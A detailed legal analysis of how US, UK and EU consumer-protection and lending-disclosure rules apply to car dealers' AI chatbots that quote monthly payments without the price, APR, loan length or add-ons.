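A chat window has enough room for four facts about a car loan. The seller might have told its assistant in the system prompt to keep replies under two sentences, but the directive refers to limits that the medium imposes, not ones the seller chooses. A seller using a voice agent has a better case for leaving terms out, because few callers would sit through a page of them, but a complete quote for the car takes perhaps fifteen seconds to say.

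Article 7 also weakens the argument that the buyer will see everything in the paperwork. If deciding to visit the dealer is a protected decision, terms that first appear at the dealer's desk come too late to inform it. A dealer could reply that the average shopper expects a chat to give only a rough figure and would have visited anyway. That reply might work if the difference is small, but it is less persuasive for a buyer who would have compared a 14.9% loan with a bank's offer before setting out.

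The rulings this analysis relies on concern a newspaper advertisement, a shop's promotion of a laptop and a cable company's customer service. Their interpretation of the directive binds courts across the EU. British courts may find the rulings persuasive but interpret their own Act. These cases do not settle how a judge would treat an AI-generated reply that is accurate but brief and incomplete, so lawyers would have to argue from them by analogy.

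### What the British regulator expects of an AI agent

The CMA published its guidance on AI agents on 9 March 2026, together with what the law firm TLT describes as a wider policy paper on agentic AI. The advice in the guidance most relevant to missing terms applies the Article 7 standard to customer-service chatbots. The CMA says a business must answer accurately about prices, products and rights, and "give consumers all the information they need to take informed decisions".

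Most of the guidance is about how to comply. A business should work out what data the agent needs, test it before launch and have someone with suitable experience regularly read its conversations with customers. If something goes wrong, the business should change the prompts or workflows quickly, especially if the agent talks to many people or to vulnerable ones. A seller that buys its assistant from a vendor should check that the vendor trained it to comply, and may break the law if nobody has trained it to do so.

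Following the advice about data would address a common cause of omissions, which is that some add-ons are recorded only in the finance office's software. The advice about reviewing transcripts is less suited to finding omissions. A reviewer who knows the returns policy will notice when an agent misstates it, but will discover that "$432 a month" includes a service contract only by comparing the quote with the finished contract. The CMA's examples are mostly faults that are visible in a transcript, such as wrong information about cancellation rights or search results that don't match the customer's request, and none is an accurate quote that leaves something out.

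### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. The proposal keeps the existing rules on misleading omissions and the same level of protection, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could then enforce the rules itself in some large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

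Article 26, the new part for AI, covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. The law firm William Fry, in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), reads it as covering both a retailer's own shopping assistant and independent agents that buy from many shops. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every contract, some, or none. For contracts the consumer has chosen to confirm, the agent would have to present key information before the consumer commits. If the company behind the agent is paid for suggesting a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose.

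Article 26 would probably not apply to a dealer's chatbot that quotes a payment and books a test drive, because the chatbot does not conclude a contract to buy a car. The article also excludes financial services, so it may not cover the loan even if a later version of the chatbot could close the sale. A European buyer who received the $432 reply would still rely on the 2005 omission rule under its new name. The conflict clause also fits a shop's own assistant poorly. The shop profits from everything the assistant sells, so a literal reading might require a warning before each purchase that tells buyers what they already know. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome several parts of the proposal but leave open how well it protects people who deal with AI agents.

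### Telling shoppers that they are talking to a machine

Other laws cover what a chatbot must disclose about itself. An early one, California's 2018 bot law, prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

The law applies only if the seller intends to mislead the shopper about the bot's identity, and does so in order to knowingly deceive the shopper about the content of the communication. A dealer who calls the assistant "Mia" and gives it a photograph of a smiling woman may meet the first requirement. The second requires something more, such as a deliberately hidden service contract, which could be enough. However, a seller that clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot is not liable under this law. If Mia's first message is "I'm a virtual assistant", the dealer has a complete defence, even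 though the disclosure does not make the quote any less misleading.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies regardless of intent. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact with people must design them so that people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty falls on the "provider", normally the vendor, though a seller that commissions an assistant and launches it under its own brand can become the provider. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of the Act's other deadlines that summer, but Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes the transparency duties as now in effect.

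California's newest law, AB 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationally. They may not present a customer-service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also let customers ask for a person during business hours, and either make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or schedule an appointment, which the law firm FKKS says must fall within one business day. Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. An earlier version allowed only five minutes and required a formal complaints process, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The final version carries penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and leaves enforcement to public prosecutors.

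The law covers sales chatbots because it defines a customer-service chatbot to include service to "prospective and existing customers" relating to a sale. But it also defines a customer as a California resident and determines residence by the customer's account address, which a first-time shopper on a dealer's website doesn't have. Prosecutors will presumably argue that lawmakers would not have mentioned prospective customers only to exclude them. The revenue threshold leaves a bigger gap, because it covers national chains and large online car retailers but excludes most single dealerships.

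### The shopper who knows it is a bot and doesn't know the fee

None of the three identity laws requires a chatbot to mention a fee. A chatbot that tells a shopper "I'm a virtual assistant" and then quotes "about $432 a month" complies with all three, even if it doesn't say that the payment includes the service contract.

A label saying that a sales assistant is an AI could prompt shoppers to check what it tells them, but it could as easily make them less careful. The CMA takes a modest version of the first view, advising businesses to disclose an AI agent where knowing about it might affect people's decisions. However, shoppers expect a car salesperson on commission to shade the truth, while they may expect a computer to get its sums right. In this case the assistant's arithmetic is correct, so a buyer who checked it against the loan papers would find no error.

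Disclosing that a sales assistant is a bot does not protect the seller under other laws. The defence in California's bot law applies only to that law, so a dealer who discloses the bot but hides an add-on can still face a claim under the state's law on unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP). In Europe, an unstated price is not "apparent from the context" just because the buyer knows the speaker is a machine.

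The right to reach a person is more useful, because a person can answer the question that the assistant avoided. It is mainly meant to help people stuck in automated systems over medication, travel or utility accounts, which is how the office of the bill's author promoted it (Office of Assemblymember Zbur, 2026). In June 2026 a business coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2026), asked lawmakers to settle whether any live representative would do or only one able to resolve the issue. A receptionist who cannot open the finance file would help a car buyer no more than the chatbot does. The appointment option also matters because many sales assistants are designed to get shoppers to book appointments, and a dealer large enough to come under the law might offer a sales visit as its answer to a request for help.

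PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the transfer to a person into their products, and that Zendesk has stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes. Cheaper transfers will help customers who know that something is wrong, but the shopper with the $432 quote has no reason to ask for a person, because the answer was quick, precise and courteous.

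## Lending disclosure rules when a chatbot quotes credit

A buyer who finances the used car quoted at "about $432 a month" must receive a document showing the 14.9% rate before the loan becomes binding. The 1968 Truth in Lending Act (TILA) requires this so that borrowers can compare offers, and Regulation Z specifies what the document contains. The dealer can get every figure in that document right even if its chatbot never mentioned the rate. Whether the chat itself breaks lending law depends mostly on the terms "advertisement" and "oral response", which regulators chose with newspapers and telephones in mind.

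### What the buyer must receive before signing

The creditor has the duty to disclose. The CFPB's *§ 1026.2 Definitions and rules of construction* defines a creditor as a business that regularly extends consumer credit and to which the buyer's debt is first payable. For car loans, "regularly" means more than 25 times in the previous calendar year. In a common arrangement, the buyer signs a contract payable to the dealer, who immediately assigns it to a bank. The dealer is then the only creditor, even though the bank approved the buyer and will collect the payments. If the buyer instead signs a note payable to the bank, the bank is the creditor.

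eCFR's *§ 1026.18 Content of disclosures* lists what the document must contain. For the example loan, the main figures would be:

| Required item | Example loan |
|---|---|
| Amount financed | $20,490 |
| Finance charge | $10,625 |
| APR | 14.9% |
| Payment schedule | 72 monthly payments of $432.15 |
| Total of payments | $31,115 |
| Total sale price | $31,115 (the same, because there is no deposit) |

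On a loan of this size, the stated finance charge can be off by at most $10. The document must also cover late charges, early repayment and the lender's claim on the car.

The CFPB's *§ 1026.17 General disclosure requirements* governs the form of these disclosures. The creditor must put them in writing that the buyer can keep, grouped together and separate from everything else. "Finance charge" and "annual percentage rate" must stand out from the other items. A dealer may deliver the document electronically if the buyer consents under the federal law on electronic signatures, so delivery through a chatbot could comply, but scattering the same figures across a conversation would not.

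The creditor must make these disclosures before "consummation", the point at which the buyer becomes contractually bound to the credit. State law determines when that happens. For a car loan, the official commentary doesn't require any minimum time between disclosure and consummation. The buyer must be free to take the document and review all of it before signing, so merely showing it to the buyer isn't enough. However, a dealer can comply in one sitting at the finance desk by handing over a contract with the disclosures printed on it, letting the buyer read and sign it, and giving the buyer a copy.

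The buyer may already have committed to the car by then. The commentary gives the example of someone who pays a nonrefundable deposit on a car, which may create a purchase contract without binding the buyer to any financing. A chatbot could therefore quote "about $432 a month" and take such a deposit before the dealer owes the written disclosure. A buyer who later saw the 14.9% rate and walked away would lose the deposit.

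The disclosure document must reflect the legal obligation between the parties, which is normally the signed contract, so it doesn't have to match the chat. If the assistant had quoted $401 for the car alone and the contract said $432, a disclosure document showing $432 would be accurate.

Even an accurate form may not make the service contract obvious. Regulation Z lets the creditor include service contracts in the "cash price", so the dealer could treat $20,490 as the price of the purchase. A separate itemization of the amount financed would normally identify a service-contract company that the dealer pays on the buyer's behalf. But the dealer is allowed to tell buyers they can request an itemization instead of providing one automatically, and many may not think to ask. If the dealer required the service contract as a condition of the loan, its price would generally count as part of the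 finance charge. The APR on this loan would then be about 17.9%, and a form showing 14.9% would be wrong.

### What an advertisement must add to a monthly payment

Regulation Z also governs credit advertising, which shoppers see well before the loan papers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.24 Advertising*, an advertisement that states "the amount of any payment" must also give any down payment, the repayment terms over the full loan and the APR. The commentary lists "$25 weekly" as an example of such a statement. A vague phrase such as "monthly payments to suit your needs" does not trigger these disclosures. Rounding a payment to "about $432" would probably not avoid the rule, since the shopper still learns the amount.

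If the chatbot's reply is an advertisement, it should say something like "$432 a month for 72 months at 14.9% APR", which a shopper could compare with a bank's offer. But the advertising rule doesn't require the dealer to state the cash price or mention the service contract. A reply that complies with that rule could still mislead the shopper about what the $432 buys, and the shopper would have to rely on deception law.

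The rule also lets a business advertise only credit terms that the creditor is prepared to offer, so an assistant could not calculate every quote at a promotional rate that no customer can get. Advertisers must also state interest as an APR. Ford's old "6%" finance plan would break that requirement today, regardless of how readers understood it.

Regulation Z is more lenient about links than the FTC's staff are. An electronic advertisement may state a payment and link directly to a table of the other terms, provided the table covers a representative range of the amounts the seller finances. A chatbot could reply "$432 a month, see terms" and comply with Regulation Z if the linked table met that standard. But a dealer who follows only Regulation Z could still face a deception case over the same message.

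The advertising rule applies to everyone who advertises consumer credit, including a shop that sends its customers to a bank for a loan. Buyers generally cannot sue under TILA to enforce it. A federal appeals court held in *Jordan v. Montgomery Ward* (1971) that Congress had not given them that right, so they must rely on regulators or state law.

### Is a one-to-one chat an advertisement?

Regulation Z defines an advertisement as "a commercial message in any medium" that promotes credit directly or indirectly, which could easily cover a chat window on a dealer's website. The commentary's examples include internet advertisements, telephone solicitations and price tags that carry credit information. But it excludes "direct personal contacts", including "cost estimates for individual consumers" and messages about the negotiation of a specific transaction.

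The dealer can point out that the shopper asked about one car and received an estimate for it. The commentary doesn't require a human to prepare the estimate or negotiations to have begun. These are good arguments when the assistant has calculated the payment from the shopper's own credit score, deposit and trade-in.

Arguments that a chatbot's quote is not advertising are weaker if every visitor who asks about the same car gets the same $432 figure. The commentary describes advertising as announcing credit "generally to prospective customers", and a chatbot that repeats a stock figure does much the same as a price tag, which people also read one at a time. A regulator could check the dealer's chat logs to see whether the assistant tailored its answers or repeated a promotion.

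Applied to different messages from the same assistant, the commentary seems to lead to different results:

| Message | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A pop-up reading "Drive this SUV for $432 a month" before the shopper types anything | Advertisement |
| An answer based on the dealer's standard rate and loan length | Uncertain |
| An answer calculated from the shopper's own credit details and trade-in | Individual estimate, so probably not an advertisement |
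| An automated text sent to everyone who left without booking | Probably an advertisement, though the dealer would call it a follow-up |

The last case is uncertain because the commentary excludes "follow-up letters" but includes letters sent in an organized solicitation. A message that software sends to hundreds of people looks more like part of an organized solicitation, even if it includes each recipient's name.

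A dealer who relies on the exclusion has some protection, because TILA protects those who comply in good faith with an official interpretation. The US Supreme Court also held in *Ford Motor Credit v. Milhollin* (1980) that judges should follow official staff views of TILA and Regulation Z unless they are demonstrably irrational, though it is debatable how much of that deference remains after the Court's *Loper Bright* decision. The statutory protection remains, but it covers only conduct that conforms to the interpretation, so the dealer must still be right that the chat counts as a personal contact. Neither the definition nor its commentary mentions chatbots. Until a court or regulator addresses them, a dealer can avoid the question by treating any stated payment as a trigger, which adds one line to the reply.

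### Spoken and typed answers

A separate rule, the CFPB's *§ 1026.26 Use of annual percentage rate in oral disclosures*, covers spoken answers about the cost of credit. A creditor who answers a question about the cost of a loan like this one must state the APR. If the creditor can't determine the exact rate in advance, it must give the APR for a sample transaction, and may then add other cost information about the customer's own deal.

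Suppose a shopper telephones the dealer and asks a voice agent, "What would it cost me to finance this car?" If the agent doesn't have the exact APR, it could say, "On a typical loan for a car like this, the APR is 14.9%. Your payment would be about $432 a month." Giving only the payment would break the rule. If the agent did have the exact APR, a literal reading of the rule would prevent it from adding the payment, because the rule then permits only the APR and certain other interest rates.

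A synthetic voice probably counts as "oral". The rule refers to a spoken response without specifying who or what speaks, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.26* applies it whenever the creditor "chooses to respond orally". A dealer who connects a voice agent to its telephone line has arguably made that choice. The dealer's better defence is that the customer didn't ask about credit. Someone who asks "What does the car cost?" may not have done so, even if the agent replies with a monthly payment.

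The rule is much harder to apply to a typed answer, because a court would have to give "oral" an unusual meaning to include typing. The commentary on advertising refers to "oral or written communication", which suggests that the drafters distinguished between the two. One could still argue that online chat has replaced the telephone and that shoppers need the same protection in both. If an assistant displays its reply and also reads it aloud, the spoken version would probably still have to meet the rule.

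A typed estimate for one shopper may therefore fall outside both rules, one because the estimate is individual and the other because it is written. A shopper who phones the dealer about financing can expect to hear an APR if the dealer answers the question, but a shopper who types the same question may not be entitled to the rate until the loan papers. This difference seems to be more an accident of old drafting than a decision that people who type need less information.

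According to the commentary to Regulation Z, a creditor does not have to give rate information orally, so a voice agent that answers a rate question with "Our finance manager will explain the rate on Saturday" complies. But if the dealer volunteers credit terms in calls made generally to prospective customers, the calls may be advertisements.

None of these rules would reliably supply all four facts missing from the $432 quote:

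| Missing fact | Chat treated as an advertisement | Spoken answer about credit cost | Written disclosure before the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash price, $18,995 | Not required | Not required | Not necessarily as a separate figure |
| Loan length, 72 months | Required | Not required | Required |
| APR, 14.9% | Required | Required, though it may be a sample rate | Required |
| Service contract, $1,495 | Not required | Not required | May appear only in an itemization |

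### Lease quotes

Leases have their own rule, Regulation M. An assistant that quotes a monthly payment without saying it is for a lease can mislead a shopper even more, because the shopper may assume the payments will buy the car when they only pay for its use. Under the rule, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, stating "the amount of any payment" in a lease advertisement triggers further disclosures. The advertiser must then make clear that the deal is a lease and give the amount due at the start, the payment schedule and whether there is a security deposit. The advertiser does not have to give an APR, but must warn of a possible charge at the end of the lease if the customer's liability depends on the car's value at that time.

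*How to Advertise Consumer Credit & Lease Terms*, a government manual for advertisers, illustrates the credit and lease rules with newspaper advertisements but says that they apply to all media. This supports applying the rules to a lease offer in a pop-up. It doesn't settle whether they cover a chatbot's individual replies, because the commentary on Regulation M also excludes personal cost estimates.

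### Abusive practices and the exclusion for car dealers

Companies that offer consumer finance must also follow a ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which the CFPB enforces. The definition of "unfair" closely follows the FTC's test, but the ban on "abusive" practices adds to it. According to the statute on govinfo, a practice can be abusive if it "materially interferes" with a consumer's ability to understand a term of a financial product. It can also be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's costs, or of the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

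Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the $432 loan, and its system prompt forbids any mention of the APR. The CFPB could argue that the instruction interferes with the customer's understanding of the loan's cost. The bank would reply that the loan papers state the rate prominently. If the chatbot calls itself "your personal loan adviser" and steers the customer to an expensive loan, the CFPB could also argue that the customer reasonably relied on it for impartial help. A 2023 CFPB policy statement treated withholding or obscuring information as possible interference, but the agency later withdrew it, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). The statute did not change, so the argument remains available, with less official support.

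The CFPB generally cannot use any of this against the dealer in the example. Congress barred the agency from exercising "any rulemaking, supervisory, enforcement or any other authority" over businesses that mainly sell and service, or lease and service, motor vehicles. The exclusion doesn't cover a dealer's direct lending to customers if the dealer does not routinely pass the contracts to an unaffiliated finance company. The CFPB can therefore act over financing quotes from these "buy here, pay here" dealers, which keep their own loans. It normally has no authority over a dealer that assigns its contracts to a bank, but the bank is not exempt.

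The CFPB added a further limit in 2015, when its rule for supervising larger car-finance companies left out certain dealers who lend directly, even though the statutory exclusion does not cover them. Under supervision, examiners regularly review a company's records and could discover a pattern of incomplete chatbot quotes before any customer complained.

Dealers outside the CFPB's authority must still follow TILA. The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation Z applies to them, and its wording is nearly the same as the CFPB's. eCFR's *Subpart C—Closed-End Credit* contains the same duty to provide written disclosures the buyer can keep, and CustomsMobile's *§ 226.26* contains the same rule on spoken answers. The FTC enforces TILA against these dealers and can bring deception cases over the same quotes. Congress also let the FTC write rules for dealers through a shorter procedure than the agency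 must use for most other businesses.

### The CFPB's chatbot report and the agency since 2023

The CFPB's most direct statement on chatbots came in its June 2023 report on banks, which was more about existing customers than shoppers. The CFPB had reviewed complaints from people who received wrong information, could not get a problem resolved or paid unnecessary fees after dealing with a chatbot. It warned that chatbots "must comply with all applicable federal consumer financial laws" and that companies could be liable if their chatbots did not. In announcing the report, the CFPB added that wrong information could lead a customer to choose the wrong product. It also advised banks against relying mainly on chatbots for customer service where the technology clearly could not meet customers' needs.

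According to a footnote, the report imposed no obligations and did not interpret any law. It therefore did not settle whether a chat reply is an advertisement or an oral response. The CFPB's website now labels the announcement as archived and possibly outdated. That label does not affect Regulation Z, which applies to a bank's chatbot as it did in 2023.

Enforcement has changed much more. Russell Vought, who became the CFPB's acting director in 2025, called the agency an "over-bloated behemoth" in its *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. The agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents in May 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. JD Supra's *CFPB and DOJ Withdraw 2023 Statement on ECOA and Noncitizen Borrowers* reports that it now issues guidance "only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens".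 Guidance that exempted chatbots from a rule could meet that test, but guidance that extended a duty to them would have difficulty meeting it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* on 1 December 2026. The report found that the bureau (CFPB) had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. The CFPB had started one enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Its staff shrank by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. The CFPB told GAO that it wanted to reduce regulatory burdens and respect the legal limits on its authority. The bureau has also withdrawn from joint enforcement with the states, which will have to bring more cases alone if they want to replace its enforcement work.

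The public may also learn less about what goes wrong. Berry (2026), in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*, reports that the agency plans to stop publishing customers' own accounts of their complaints because it considers them one-sided. These accounts cannot prove that a bank broke the law, but they are one of the few ways an outsider can find out that a chatbot left something out. A complaint category such as "trouble getting a loan" would not reveal the omission.

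A change of leadership could alter these policies. *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (Berry, 2026) reports that Mark Paoletta, the agency's chief legal officer, replaced Vought as acting director in August. Republican senators have sent President Trump's nominee for permanent director to the full Senate for a vote, according to Law360's *Republicans Move Trump's CFPB Pick Ahead To Full Senate*.

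### Explanations and human help in the European Union

EU law relies less on a final document. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to explain a proposed loan well enough for the consumer to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. The explanation must be free, come before the contract, and cover the loan's main features, the consequences of missing payments and any extra services offered with the loan. The duty can extend to a dealer who arranges the credit.

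To meet this duty for the $432 loan, a European lender would need someone, or perhaps some software, to explain what the 14.9% rate and the six-year term mean for this buyer. Pointing to a form that states the rate would not be enough. The service contract would probably need explaining too, if the dealer offered it together with the loan. The explanation can still come after the chat, at the dealer's desk. European buyers are better protected at that stage because they normally have 14 days to withdraw from the credit agreement, while US federal law gives no general right to cancel a car loan.

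The directive also requires more of credit advertising than Regulation Z does. An advertisement that gives any figure for the cost of credit must provide standard information, including the cash price when the credit is for a particular product. A European version of the $432 advertisement would therefore have to state the car's price as well as the APR. A dealer might still argue, as in the United States, that a private reply to one shopper isn't advertising.

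A second directive from 2023 covers financial services sold at a distance and has applied since 19 June 2026. It also requires adequate explanations. If a company uses online tools, which the directive's preamble says include chatbots, the consumer can ask for a human before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. California's new law gives customers of large companies a similar way to reach a human, but the EU right has no revenue threshold and applies only to financial services.

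The EU right to a human may not help a shopper who chats with a dealer online and then signs the loan in the showroom, because that loan isn't made entirely at a distance. The right fits an online loan better, but a lender could still argue that it doesn't apply to an ordinary consumer loan, because the second directive generally gives way to more specific EU laws with their own rules on explanations, such as the Consumer Credit Directive. The credit directive gives borrowers a narrower right to human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by automated means. That right wouldn't help a shopper who wanted to know what "about $432 a month" included.

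## Rules for car dealers and what they require of a dealer's chatbot

Federal lending law doesn't make a dealer's chatbot state the cash price of a car, even if a court treats the chat as an advertisement. Since 1 October 2026, California has required dealers to give the price in their first written reply about a specific car, whether or not the shopper asked about money. State lawmakers modelled the requirement on an FTC rule that never came into force.

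### The federal rule

In 2010 Congress gave the FTC a shorter procedure for making rules about car dealers. The agency held three public meetings on car sales the next year, then spent a decade bringing individual cases and publishing advice. In July 2022 it proposed a rule because, it said, bait-and-switch offers and hidden charges had persisted. The FTC received more than 27,000 comments. It published the final version, *Combating Auto Retail Scams Trade Regulation Rule* (2024), on 4 January 2024 and gave dealers until 30 July to comply.

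The rule would have required a dealer to state a car's full cash price, excluding only government charges, in its first response about that car. If the dealer mentioned a monthly payment, it would also have had to give the total of all the payments. A chatbot that answered "about $432 a month" would have had to add the $18,995 cash price and the $31,115 total. In a chat window, these disclosures had to be "unavoidable", so putting them behind a link that shoppers could ignore would probably have violated the rule.

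The rule would also have stopped the dealer from charging for the service contract without the buyer's "express, informed consent". The buyer could give that consent only after learning what the charge was for and what it would cost over the whole loan. Neither a signature alone nor a box the dealer had already ticked would have been enough.

In its central estimate, the FTC put the rule's benefits at $16.2 billion and its costs at $1.3 billion over ten years, with future amounts discounted at 3% a year. About 92% of the benefit was time buyers would save while shopping. In an announcement that a California Assembly committee later quoted, the FTC put the saving at 72 million hours a year, which implies a value of about $24 an hour. The FTC also said in the announcement that consumers would gain more than $3.4 billion a year, while the ten-year estimate works out at about $1.9 billion a year.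 The difference may come from lower car prices, which help buyers at dealers' expense and so add little to a net total.

The result did not depend heavily on the FTC's assumptions about labour costs. When the FTC multiplied those costs by ten, it still estimated a net benefit of $5.1 billion. But no dealer ever had to follow the rule, so nobody could check the forecast of time saved. The FTC also acknowledged that dealers might respond by putting less information in their advertisements, a possible cost it could not measure.

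Dealers predicted that the rule would make buying a car take longer. Mike Stanton, president of the National Automobile Dealers Association, called it "rushed, poorly researched, and unnecessary" (NADA, 2025). Fox Rothschild's *In Victory for Auto Dealers, Federal Court Strikes Down FTC’s CARS Rule* quotes the association as expecting "massive amounts of time, complexity, paperwork and cost" for virtually every customer. Some of that is plausible for a finance desk that must collect a separate consent for each charge, but less so for a chatbot, which can add a price to a reply automatically. Stating the cash price was also the cheapest part of the rule in the FTC's central estimate, at $46 million across the industry over ten years.

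### Why the court vacated it

On 27 January 2025 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the rule by two votes to one because the FTC had skipped an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. In such a notice, an agency describes a problem and asks for suggestions before it proposes a rule.

Congress had exempted dealer rules from the notice requirement, but the FTC's own regulations still required notice for "any trade regulation rule proceeding". The FTC argued that its car rule rested on the 2010 law and so fell under a different part of those regulations, which did not require it. In *National Automobile Dealers Association v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Higginbotham (2025) rejected this argument. He reasoned that the 2010 law only relaxed the procedure for using a power the FTC already had over dealers, so the regulations governing that power still applied.

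The FTC also argued that the mistake was harmless, because the dealers had commented at length on the 2022 proposal. The majority thought an earlier notice might have changed the final rule, partly because the FTC had already revised its proposal in response to comments. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, citing a decade of public meetings and more than 100,000 consumer complaints. He said the dealers had not shown that the missing notice harmed them.

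The dealers had also argued that the FTC gave no reasoned basis for the rule and misjudged its costs and benefits. The majority did not decide those points, so the ruling does not settle whether the disclosures were worthwhile. The FTC could start again by issuing the notice. States do not have to follow the FTC's procedures, and a California senator introduced a bill less than a month after the ruling.

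### What the first written reply must contain in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's CARS Act on 6 October 2025. The act, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 766* (2025), requires dealers to disclose a car's "total price" in any advertisement that refers to a specific car for sale or gives a money amount or financing term for one. Dealers must also disclose it in their first written communication with a consumer that refers to a specific car for sale or gives a money amount or financing term for any car.

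If a shopper asks whether the used car in the example is still available and the assistant replies, "Yes, would you like to see it on Saturday?", the reply must also include the $18,995 price because it refers to a specific car. A dealer can't avoid this duty by forbidding its assistant to discuss money. If the shopper then asks about another car, the assistant should give that car's price too, because the Act refers to the dealer's first response "regarding that specific vehicle".

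The total price includes any dealer markup and anything already installed on the car, and the dealer may not subtract a rebate from it. A service contract is not installed on the car, so the total price in the example stays at $18,995. If the dealer had instead applied $1,495 of paint protection before listing the car, the total price would be $20,490. The Act is therefore better at disclosing add-ons installed before listing than contracts sold in the finance office.

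California law excludes taxes and certain fees from the total price, including the dealer's own charge for processing documents. Excluding that charge conflicts with the FTC's position. In March 2026 the FTC warned 97 dealer groups by letter that advertised prices must include all mandatory fees. The template letter, the FTC's *Deceptive Pricing*, exempts only required government charges. According to the Greater Los Angeles New Car Dealers Association's *California's CARS Act Makes First Communication Compliance Critical* (2026), the agency confirmed in April that document fees belong in the price in every state.

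If the dealer charges $85 for documents, for example, it can comply with the California Act by quoting $18,995, but the FTC would expect $19,080. An assistant could satisfy both by writing, "The car is $18,995 plus an $85 document fee, so $19,080 before taxes and registration." Each of the FTC's warning letters raises a concern without concluding that the dealer did anything wrong, and a court would still have to decide whether a particular price was deceptive. The letters still matter to dealers because the FTC is already suing some of them over hidden fees. In May the agency published the list of recipients, which includes several of the country's largest car retailers, according to NIADA's *FTC Names 97 Dealership Groups Warned Over Deceptive Pricing*.

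### Whether chat counts as writing

The Act doesn't define "written communication", but typed words are written in the ordinary sense, and courts must interpret the Act liberally to protect buyers. A dealer could argue that lawmakers regarded electronic messages as a separate category, because the definition of an auction refers to "oral, written, or electronic exchanges". That argument is weak because the phrase describes ways of bidding, and if electronic messages were not written, the price duty wouldn't cover a dealer's emails either.

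Dealers' advisers expect the duty to cover chat. The article from the Los Angeles dealers' association lists email, text, chat, direct messages and automatic website replies. CarPro's *California CARS Act Coming Soon* lists chat systems among the things the Act will affect. Neither article is a legal ruling, and the Los Angeles one also promotes a compliance product. The association's reading is still useful evidence, because dealers have good reason to prefer a narrower one.

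Dealers must make the disclosure "clearly and conspicuously", another phrase the Act doesn't define. The Assembly committee noted that an existing California statute defines similar wording as larger type, contrasting type or colour, or text set off by symbols. For an assistant, putting the price on its own line in bold would be less risky than putting it in the middle of a paragraph about the car's features.

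ComplyAuto Guardian, the product in the Los Angeles article, places a "magic link" in a dealer's first-response templates for email, text and chat. According to the article, the link helps ensure that the messages include the total price. If shoppers must click the link to see the price, the dealer risks violating the Act, which requires the price "in the dealer's first response". A dealer can avoid this risk by putting the price in the message itself.

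ComplyAuto's *California Enacts the “CARS Act,” Overhauling Vehicle Sales and Leasing Rules* predicts that this duty will be the hardest for dealers to meet, because they can't easily tell whether a salesperson gave the price before sending anything else. Software should in principle be more reliable than a busy salesperson, but a shopper may receive an automatic email, a salesperson's text and a chatbot's greeting within a few minutes, all from systems that don't share records. The simplest solution is for each system to state the price the first time it mentions a car, even if another already has.

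### Later messages about payments and add-ons

Once the shopper and dealer are negotiating over a specific car, written statements about payments and add-ons trigger further duties. In a chat about the example car, the Act would apply roughly as follows.

| What the assistant writes | What the dealer must add |
|---|---|
| "Yes, it's still available." (first reply about the car) | The total price, $18,995 |
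| "It would be about $432 a month." | The total of the payments, $31,115, at least once |
| "That includes our service contract." | That the contract is optional and the buyer can have the car without it |
| "Over 84 months it would be about $394." | That lower monthly payments often increase the total |
| "Our finance team will explain the rate on Saturday." | Nothing |

If the quoted total assumes a deposit or trade-in, the dealer must also state the assumed amount. In the fourth message, the longer loan would cost about $33,116, some $2,000 more than the original. The dealer should probably state that total too, because the assistant has quoted a new monthly payment. That figure would be more informative to the shopper than the general warning.

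The Act does not require the chat to mention the APR or the length of the loan. A shopper who knows the monthly payment and the total can divide the total by the monthly payment and find that there are 72 payments. If the shopper then enters $18,995 into a loan calculator as the amount borrowed, not knowing that the loan also covers a service contract, the calculator will show a rate of about 17.9% instead of the 14.9% in the loan papers. The mismatch might prompt a question, but few people will do that much arithmetic before a test drive.

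A dealer has several arguments for leaving out even the $31,115. One is that the payment disclosures apply only "during the negotiation to purchase or lease a specific vehicle", and a shopper asking for a rough figure hasn't begun to negotiate. A buyer could reply that most negotiations start with asking what a car costs. The duty to disclose the price in the first reply has no such condition, so it is much harder to avoid.

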